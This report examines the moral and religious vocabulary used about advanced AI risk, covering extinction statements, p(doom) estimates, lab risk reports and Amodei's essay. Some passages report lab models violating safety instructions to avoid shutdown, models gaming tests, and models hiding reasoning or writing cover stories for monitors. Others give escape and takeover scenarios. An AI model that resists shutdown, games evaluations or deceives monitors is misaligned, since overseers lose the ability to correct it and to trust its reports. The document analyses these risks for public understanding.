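# Moral and religious language about the dangers of advanced AI

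## The people, the dangers and the words they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do work that people do by thinking, such as writing, programming and medical diagnosis. Advanced AI matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act on its own. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The people who build these systems, and the people who oppose or doubt them, disagree about how dangerous they are. They also describe the danger in different moral terms. Some give a probability of human extinction, while others speak of injustice, national security, humanity's immaturity as a species, or demons, idols and the Antichrist. Their choice of words affects the response they call for, such as arms control if AI is a weapon or repentance if it is an idol.

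### The dangers

Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers feed large amounts of text, images or sound to a neural network, a web of connected processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Later training rewards the system for passing tests. The result may be an agent, a system that plans and uses tools to reach a goal with little supervision. Nobody writes the system's goals into it directly, so researchers treat alignment as a problem. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity intend.

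Loss of control happens if alignment fails badly enough. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a blunter definition in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto. He said that in an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and a president who wanted to stop them would fare no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. Existential risk covers both, since it means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

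Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system that does what it is told to cause harm, such as through fraud, a cyberattack or a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

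A danger related to misuse is that a government, company or faction could use AI to seize power and put itself beyond challenge. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel thinks that the concentration of AI in so few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture".

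Economists are split on job loss. Some expect new work to replace the old, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, found no effect on total employment, only signs of weaker demand for beginners in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Some harm has already happened. The United Nations panel lists sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, and it links several deaths to chatbots that agreed with whatever a user believed. Many of these harms do the most damage to people who were already badly off.

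The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and this affects the language people use about them. Reporters can interview the victims of deepfakes, but no AI takeover has happened yet, so people who fear one have to argue from laboratory tests and forecasts or tell a story about what comes next.

During 2026, people who fear advanced AI gained more evidence to cite. In February, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. In July, the United Nations panel reported that AI systems in laboratories had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. (Bengio chairs one of these groups and co-chairs the other, so their findings are not wholly independent.) Also in July, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform. In early September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic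 put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. People in the field call such a personal estimate a p(doom). According to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, warnings about superintelligence reached a wide public after the attack and the researcher's estimate.

In November, Mills (2026) reported testimony from inside the companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some people want the training of new models to stop entirely. They explained that models rewarded for passing tests get better at gaming them as they grow more capable. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it answered, but the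 most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story. The sources are anonymous, and their fears don't measure the risk, but the companies conceded a good deal in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

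### The speakers

Most of the discussion of AI's dangers comes from five groups. One is the laboratory leaders, who run the companies that build the strongest systems. The best known are Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and several of them warn the public about the systems they sell.

Researchers who want AI development stopped propose measures ranging from a pause to a ban. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped lead a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 33,000 people signed it. Opponents call such people "doomers", a usually hostile label for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

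Critics who focus on AI's present harms think this attention is misplaced. Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the news agency AP (2025) that people who fear a godlike AI are "really detached from reality".

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, and many of them emphasize that delay would postpone cures and longer lives. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) lists accelerationism among the belief systems that shape the AI race, along with transhumanism, the view that technology should overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

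Religious authorities range from Pope Leo XIV to the pastors of small churches, and they disagree. According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the New Testament scholar N.T. Wright warns that AI threatens human flourishing but regards speculation about the Antichrist as a "very American" concern. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ before the end of the world.

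In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticise as oversimplified the popular division of people worried about AI into two camps, one concerned with extinction and the other with injustice. They do find real differences. Researchers who fear extinction tend to reason in utilitarian terms and to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while critics of present harms give priority to people who are already most burdened. These critics also hold that developers have a lot of control over what their technology does and should answer for it, whereas those who fear extinction see developers as partly constrained by competition and geopolitics. But Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups want regulation and think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Individuals don't always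 fit this division either. Christiano, for example, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and wants the laboratories to stop work on their algorithms.

### Four questions to ask of a text

A moral vocabulary is a set of words that speakers use to tell others what is bad about a thing, who is responsible for it and what ought to be done. It is closely similar to what communication researchers call a frame. In *Framing*, an article first published in 1993, Entman (2015) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a thing and making them stand out, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the matter to be atheistic aggression and presented American support for the other side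 as the remedy.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any readers.

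His scheme, slightly altered, yields four questions for any text about AI:

1. What is the danger?
2. Who is answerable for it?
3. What standard makes it wrong?
4. What should be done?

The question about answerability differs from Entman's, which is about causes. A flood has causes but no culprit, whereas an AI system may cause a death and a court will still want to know who built and released it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was talking about answerability when he launched the scientific panel's report. He told an audience of governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," as UN News (2026) reported, which denied them the excuse of ignorance.

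Christiano answers most of the questions outright. He says that the danger is a takeover, that the laboratories are doing work they ought not to do, and that they should stop. A listener has to infer his standard, mainly from his expectation that many people would die. For Baker, the danger is the fantasy itself, held by people who, as he told AP, "have billions of dollars to actually enact their ideas".

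Omissions also matter. Entman notes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered a choice between immediate war and sanctions likely to be followed by war, and left out negotiation. A speaker who asks only whether America or China will build superintelligence first similarly leaves out the option that nobody builds it.

### Religious words and their uses

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation". It now means the end of the world, but in ancient Jewish and Christian texts it meant the unveiling of a new one. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, told AP that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative". Apocalypses encouraged people suffering hardship or persecution by promising that God would end it. In that older sense, the Silicon Valley optimists who expect a new age of human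 evolution are the apocalyptic ones.

Eschatology is teaching about the end of history, judgment and salvation. A book extract in ThePrint describes the ancient pattern, in which evil appears victorious until a future redemption abolishes it by transforming the world and humanity. According to Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, futurists' stories about AI follow the same order, with upheaval and then a new Eden. Eschatology can also be brief and calm, as in the Christian Post opinion piece *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), which continues from its title with the words "Jesus Christ will."

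Modern warnings differ from the ancient texts in the role they give their audience. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, argues that apocalyptic stories about climate change and AI present a catastrophe as inevitable and yet avoidable if people intervene now. Such stories give moral weight to present choices and help justify political action and spending. The persecuted readers of an ancient apocalypse had no comparable influence over the outcome, and their part was to hold out until God brought about the end.

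Idolatry is treating something made by people as if it were God. The classic mockery of it is in Isaiah 44, where a man burns half a log to cook his dinner and bows down to the other half. Calling AI an idol, unlike calling it dangerous, blames the people who worship it. The charge doesn't require the idol to have any power, so a critic could think today's AI feeble and overpriced and still call its admirers idolaters.

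In this report's own classification, speakers use religious words to state a belief, draw an image or make an accusation. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, was stating a belief when he began a sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Higgins (2026) reported the sermon for The Wall Street Journal in *AI Has a God Problem*. Hutchinson told Higgins that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had seen no anxiety, even about wars or the economy, that matched the present anxiety about AI. Such beliefs need not be Christian. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans to merge with machines, eventually said "Yes" when AP asked him whether AI was his religion.

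People who use religious images to describe AI may or may not believe the doctrine behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped lay the foundation for today's systems, told AP, "It really is godlike." He was talking about power, and he also expects that religion "will be in trouble" once people create other thinking beings. Musk's "demon" and Pope Leo's Tower of Babel are also images, although the pope, unlike Hinton, believes in the God of the story.

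An accusation treats an opponent's view as a bad religion. Tegmark accuses some companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", which comes close to calling them idolaters. Amodei has similarly complained that some people who warn of AI's risks think about them in a quasi-religious way. A single speech can contain both an accusation and an image. After making his accusation, Tegmark drew an image from the religious texts and Greek myths in which humans play god and suffer for it.

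## Extinction warnings, from the 2023 statement to calls for a ban

The best-known secular warning about advanced AI is a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, and hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed it. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and goes on to rank that risk with other dangers to whole societies, giving pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It gives no probability or date, and no explanation of how AI might kill everyone. Over the next three years, people who feared extinction became much more specific about how it would happen, who would be to blame and what governments should forbid.

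### The Statement on AI Risk

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested keeping the statement to a single sentence because more people would agree on it than on a long letter. The organisers thought experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and wanted to show how many experts shared them. An announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without ridicule.

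The signatories mattered more than the argument, since the one-sentence statement contains hardly any. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

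A chief executive could sign the 2023 statement because it accuses nobody. Its grammatical subject is "Mitigating", an action that no particular person performs, and "extinction from AI" makes the danger sound as if it comes from the technology by itself. The signatories name a danger and a remedy of sorts, which is to give it high priority worldwide. They don't state the moral standard, presumably because few readers need telling that extinction is bad. They also don't say who is answerable, although several of them were building the systems in question.

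Pandemics and nuclear war also differ from each other. Often no one is responsible for a pandemic, and governments prepare for it much as they prepare for floods, whereas people would be responsible for a nuclear war, and governments own the weapons. Neither case resembles a private company that develops a dangerous product to sell. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, used both comparisons in the press release. He wanted the kind of conversations about AI that nuclear scientists had "before the creation of the atomic bomb", and he pointed out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19. He was also encouraged that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, though that cooperation left thousands of warheads in existence. The statement calls only for mitigating the risk from AI, which a laboratory can promise to do while it trains ever stronger models.

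Critics soon objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms or serves the companies' interests. But the statement achieved its organisers' aim. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book replaces the word "risk" with a flat prediction that every human being will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods, or with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The investor Peter Thiel has named Yudkowsky in lectures on the Antichrist.

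Their argument starts from how AI systems are trained. No programmer writes a system's behaviour directly, so they describe modern systems as grown rather than built. An engineer can consult the drawings to find out why a bridge fell, but there are no such drawings of a trained network's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to behave well does not give it good goals. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored a taste for sugar in our ancestors because sweet food gave them energy, which helped them pass on their genes. Their descendants kept the taste but invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained to please its users would similarly acquire preferences that happened to go along with pleasing users during training. Once it was powerful enough, it would satisfy those preferences in ways nobody had foreseen.

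Such a system need not hate people to come into conflict with them. Whatever its goals, it would have a use for energy, raw materials and freedom from interference, and people use energy and materials and could interfere with it. The book argues that humanity would lose the resulting contest but doesn't claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can safely predict the result. The middle part of the book is a story in which an AI escapes its makers and kills everyone, presented as one possible course of events.

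Their answer to people who would rather learn from mistakes, as aircraft designers did, is that this problem allows only one serious attempt. Researchers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the first system able to take over will differ from those in that crucial respect. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be left to correct them.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone has a duty to stop. If they are right, the usual excuse for racing, that a less careful competitor would otherwise win, fails because the careful builder would die along with everyone else. They want an international treaty to monitor powerful AI chips and halt work towards superintelligence, with military force as a last resort against anyone who defies it. The British publisher's description of their case uses the phrase "global suicide bomb", a strong but slightly misleading image,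 since a suicide bomber means to kill and the developers in the book would die of their own error.

The argument depends heavily on the certainty of the prediction. Someone who faces a 10% risk might accept it in exchange for cures or wealth, and would want to know how large the benefits are. If a machine is sure to kill everyone, there are no benefits to weigh, because nobody will be alive to enjoy them.

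Reviewers objected to this certainty. A reviewer in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, credits the authors with persuasive prose but finds that their central thesis "remains unproven". The reviewer thinks they have not settled, and perhaps cannot settle, how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. They also leave open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This last gap seems the most damaging, because several years of weaker but alarming systems could teach researchers a good deal or frighten governments into acting, which would somewhat weaken the claim that there is only one attempt.

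Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* focuses more on tone, saying that the book's authors "have reached new heights of unambivalence". It places this tone within a dispute among people who all fear AI. Moderates think cautious language keeps them on speaking terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI's leaders think the public is tired of polished messages and might rise up against AI if somebody put the case plainly. According to the reviewer, both sides are sincere, and each also thinks its own style is better publicity.

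Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the complaint. They reply, in the book and its online supplement, that a forecaster can be sure of an outcome while knowing little about the route to it. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the "one easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to predict is that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. People are confident about chess programs because they have watched them win many games, but nobody has yet watched a superintelligence do anything. Confidence about superintelligence has to come from the earlier steps of the argument, about training and goals, which are the ones in dispute.

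Still, a reader can support a halt without being certain that the argument is right. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance of being right has a reason to want a halt, but then has to explain why that level of risk is unacceptable.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A petition published a month after the book asks for a halt without asking anybody to agree that death is certain. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until two conditions hold:

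1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed the 2023 sentence, did not sign this one.

The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months. The prohibition has no end date, which shifts the burden of proof to any company that wants to build superintelligence, since the company must first persuade scientists and the public. The drafters don't say how broad a consensus must be or who would certify it, and "public" could mean the voters of one country or the whole world. An American majority in favour would presumably not satisfy someone in Kenya, who would face the same danger.

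Given current public opinion, the second condition would not be met anyway. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. The organisers chose the poll's wording, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The preamble names a wider range of dangers than the 2023 statement did. It lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally "even potential human extinction". People who think extinction is far-fetched can therefore sign for other reasons. Human-rights lawyers and Catholic theologians both use the word "dignity".

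The breadth helped attract religious signatories. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists faith leaders second in its headline, ahead of policymakers. One of them is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The release also includes comments from individual signatories, among them Prince Harry, who wants AI to serve humanity. The statement has no religious vocabulary, so a friar who signs it endorses a ban and two conditions without having to give his theological reasons.

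Unlike the 2023 organisers, those of 2025 say who is at fault. In their press release, they complain that technology companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or "broad public consent". The 2023 statement did not mention consent, and it matters little in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since no public could sensibly agree to certain death. Consent becomes important when the danger is uncertain and somebody has to decide whether to take the risk.

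### Probabilities in public, September to November 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post was viewed more than 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

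Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, then wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), but this qualification received less attention than his number.

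Coxon and Hubinger agree about the facts but describe them in different moral terms. Coxon accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives, which wrongs those people even if no disaster follows. Hubinger says how likely he thinks disaster is and that a plan is missing, and he comes closest to a moral judgment when he defends his employer's effort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports Marks's explanation that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon knew that reasoning but no longer accepted it. He had seen colleagues "locked in a race to get there first", and he left the industry.

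Hubinger's 10% is a p(doom), a figure nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. One way to estimate p(doom) is to divide the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose six things have to happen, from developers finding it feasible to build powerful agents to those agents permanently disempowering humanity. A forecaster who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%. One who thinks each step is 60% likely gets just under 5%. Their modest disagreement about each step makes the first estimate more than five times the second, so the first forecaster sounds much more alarmed.

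Surveys have a related problem. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts poll of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The respondents were evidently expressing serious worry rather than reporting a measurement.

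In November, Paul Christiano opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", in Wells's transcription. He objected to a takeover even if people survive it, so his fear was partly about who rules, which neither the word "extinction" nor a death toll covers. He traced the danger to the same gaming of tests that company insiders described to Axios, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

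A few days later Christiano gave a long interview as a private citizen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that, without any slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He proposes halting work on algorithms until the laboratories can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway, and the American companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

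These estimates circulate together in news reports, but they concern different events.

| Speaker | Event | Estimate | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | above 10% | a decade | Axios |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | not stated | Axios |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | not stated | Axios |
| Christiano | AI takeover | about 10% | next year | Constantin |
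| Christiano | an AI exists that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 | a year | Patel |
| Christiano | disaster, if developers go as fast as they can | 50% | not stated | Mowshowitz |

If a takeover requires an AI of the kind Christiano describes, his one-year figures are consistent and imply that such an AI, if it exists, has roughly a 30% chance of taking over within the year. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%, because a future that goes really badly might still have people in it.

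### What a 10% chance amounts to

The usual way to compare an uncertain disaster with a certain one is to calculate its expected value. This means multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10%, and the world's population as 8 billion:

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 deaths + 0.90 × 0 deaths = 800,000,000 expected deaths

In this example, the figure of 800 million deaths is an average of two outcomes, everyone dying and no one dying, weighted by their chances. It is useful for setting priorities. Even with a 1% chance of extinction, the figure is 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and a government that spends heavily to prevent wars would struggle to explain ignoring the risk. Some critics compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in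 God.

The total depends heavily on what is counted. Someone who cares about future generations might include 100 billion future people, and a 10% chance of extinction then adds 10 billion lives to the expected loss. An accelerationist might instead count the lives that AI could save. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would soon prevent half of those deaths should all go well, a 90% chance of that outcome means 27 million expected lives saved a year. After thirty years, the gains exceed the 800 million expected deaths. On those assumptions, taking the gamble has the higher expected value.

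Many people would still think the gamble wrong, because they did not consent to it. A patient with a fatal disease may accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. A surgeon who performed it on a healthy stranger without permission would commit a crime, even though the operation was no more likely to kill. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This comparison understates the objection to what the laboratories are doing, because passengers can refuse to board.

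But consent can't be the whole answer. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid driving. Societies instead let an accountable authority set the acceptable level of danger and require drivers to carry insurance so that victims are compensated. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so it matters even more who sets the level. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, highlights Coxon's argument that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. The signatories of the 2025 statement would give scientists and the public a veto, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the United States ban superintelligence by law.

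The calculation also doesn't show who is responsible. Suppose one company's withdrawal would lower the risk from 10% to 9.5%. Its share would be half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths. But Anthropic's staff, as Coxon described them to the public, believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. If they are right, their withdrawal would raise the risk, and by the same arithmetic, staying would count as saving lives. Every competitor can reason this way about the others, so the race continues and no one counts as at fault. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in such a project at all won't change their mind because of either figure.

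Some of the anger in September came from people who did not believe the estimate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He is still outraged, because the researchers believe they are building something like a weapon of mass destruction and continue anyway. Hubinger made a prediction and demanded nothing, so "threatened" is the wrong word. The underlying charge is harder to dismiss. If people are to blame for risks they think they are imposing, a high p(doom) counts against a builder who holds it, even if it turns out to be far too high.

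### The wording of risk reports

In formal assessments of their current models, the laboratories mostly describe risk in words instead of percentages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It judges "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly that a model has dangerous goals throughout its behaviour and nobody has noticed, to be "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that judgement with four claims, each stated only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger case if they are independent, but they add up to much less if one flaw affects them all. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a flaw.

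METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and little to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their own review as relatively lightweight and said that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

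A second assessment, with much more access to internal data, came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

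The report's "low" and Hubinger's "above 10%" are compatible, although they sound contradictory coming from the same company. The report is about models that existed in July, while Hubinger was talking about a decade of stronger ones. If the July models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, the report's reassurance will no longer hold as capabilities grow.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has long studied AI risk, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the danger even a few months ahead. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to pass them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public.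 Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

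## Dario Amodei's essay on the adolescence of technology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about the danger, in a much warmer style than his company's risk report. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on his personal website. It is the darker companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. He hoped to "jolt people awake" to the danger and to set himself apart from people who, in his view, talk about it badly.

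### Adolescence, a country of geniuses and a battle plan

Amodei opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel choosing humanity's representative to an alien civilisation asks an astronomer what one question she would ask the aliens. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had the answer. He believes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which will test whether it is mature enough for almost unimaginable power.

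The adolescence metaphor makes immaturity humanity's main fault, and people forgive teenagers a good deal. Because everyone goes through adolescence, the metaphor also makes it sound silly to ask whether to go through this transition at all, leaving only the question of how to do it well. Amodei writes that humanity is "about to be handed" the power of advanced AI, in a sentence that doesn't name who is handing it over. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a review from the UIC Law Library, compares humanity to a teenager who has just received the keys to a supercar, which at least invites readers to ask which adult handed them over.

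Amodei then moves from the coming-of-age metaphor to national security. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state around 2027, when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world and can act ten times as fast as other countries. He thinks a competent official would probably report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

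National security advisers don't wait for proof that a new power is hostile, so the briefing makes precaution look like ordinary competence. It also describes a strange technology in familiar political terms, since a country can have ambitions, supply mercenaries or fall under a dictator. But this country would belong to a company that had trained all its inhabitants and was renting them out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the geniuses to start building better AI immediately, so he thinks it is a mistake to plan for a stable population of them.

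Amodei organises the essay around the adviser's worries, which are five classes of risk. He takes three of the five section titles from fiction.

| Class of risk | What the adviser would ask | Section title and its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | Is the country hostile, and could it dominate the world? | "I'm sorry, Dave", from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Misuse for destruction | Could terrorists use its geniuses to kill on a larger scale? | "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy |
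| Misuse for seizing power | Could a dictator or company that controls it rule everyone else? | "The odious apparatus", from Winston Churchill's phrase about Nazi rule |
| Economic disruption | Could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if peaceful? | "Player piano", from Kurt Vonnegut's novel about automation |
| Indirect effects | Could the sheer speed of change destabilise society? | "Black seas of infinity", from a horror story by H.P. Lovecraft |

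Amodei offers the beginnings of a "battle plan" against these risks. To keep AI from going rogue, he wants to train Anthropic's model, Claude, on a written "constitution" of values, examine its inner workings, publish any problems and pass laws that make other companies equally open. His defenses against biological weapons include filters that block dangerous answers and add close to 5% to the cost of running some models. He would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but forbid those democracies to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He proposes progressive taxes to address the economic damage, and reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

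Amodei's image of a battle implies an enemy, and he ranks those who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies that are strong in AI come second. AI companies come fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. Mowshowitz thinks fourth place is suspiciously low. He agrees with Amodei about withholding chips, but doubts that such an adversarial view of the world will lead to good results. The military image fits rogue AI least well, because the enemy would be an AI company's own product.

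### What Amodei means by doomerism

Before describing the risks, Amodei sets rules for discussing them, and the first is to "avoid doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way".

Amodei's reasons for avoiding religious language about AI risk are mostly political. He writes that many people had thought soberly about the risk for years, but that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was bound to follow, and says the subject became polarised and then gridlocked. By 2026, he argues, politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities,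 even though the danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He therefore asks people to use language that is "sober, fact-based, and well equipped to survive changing tides", to admit uncertainty openly, and to keep government intervention as "surgical" as possible.

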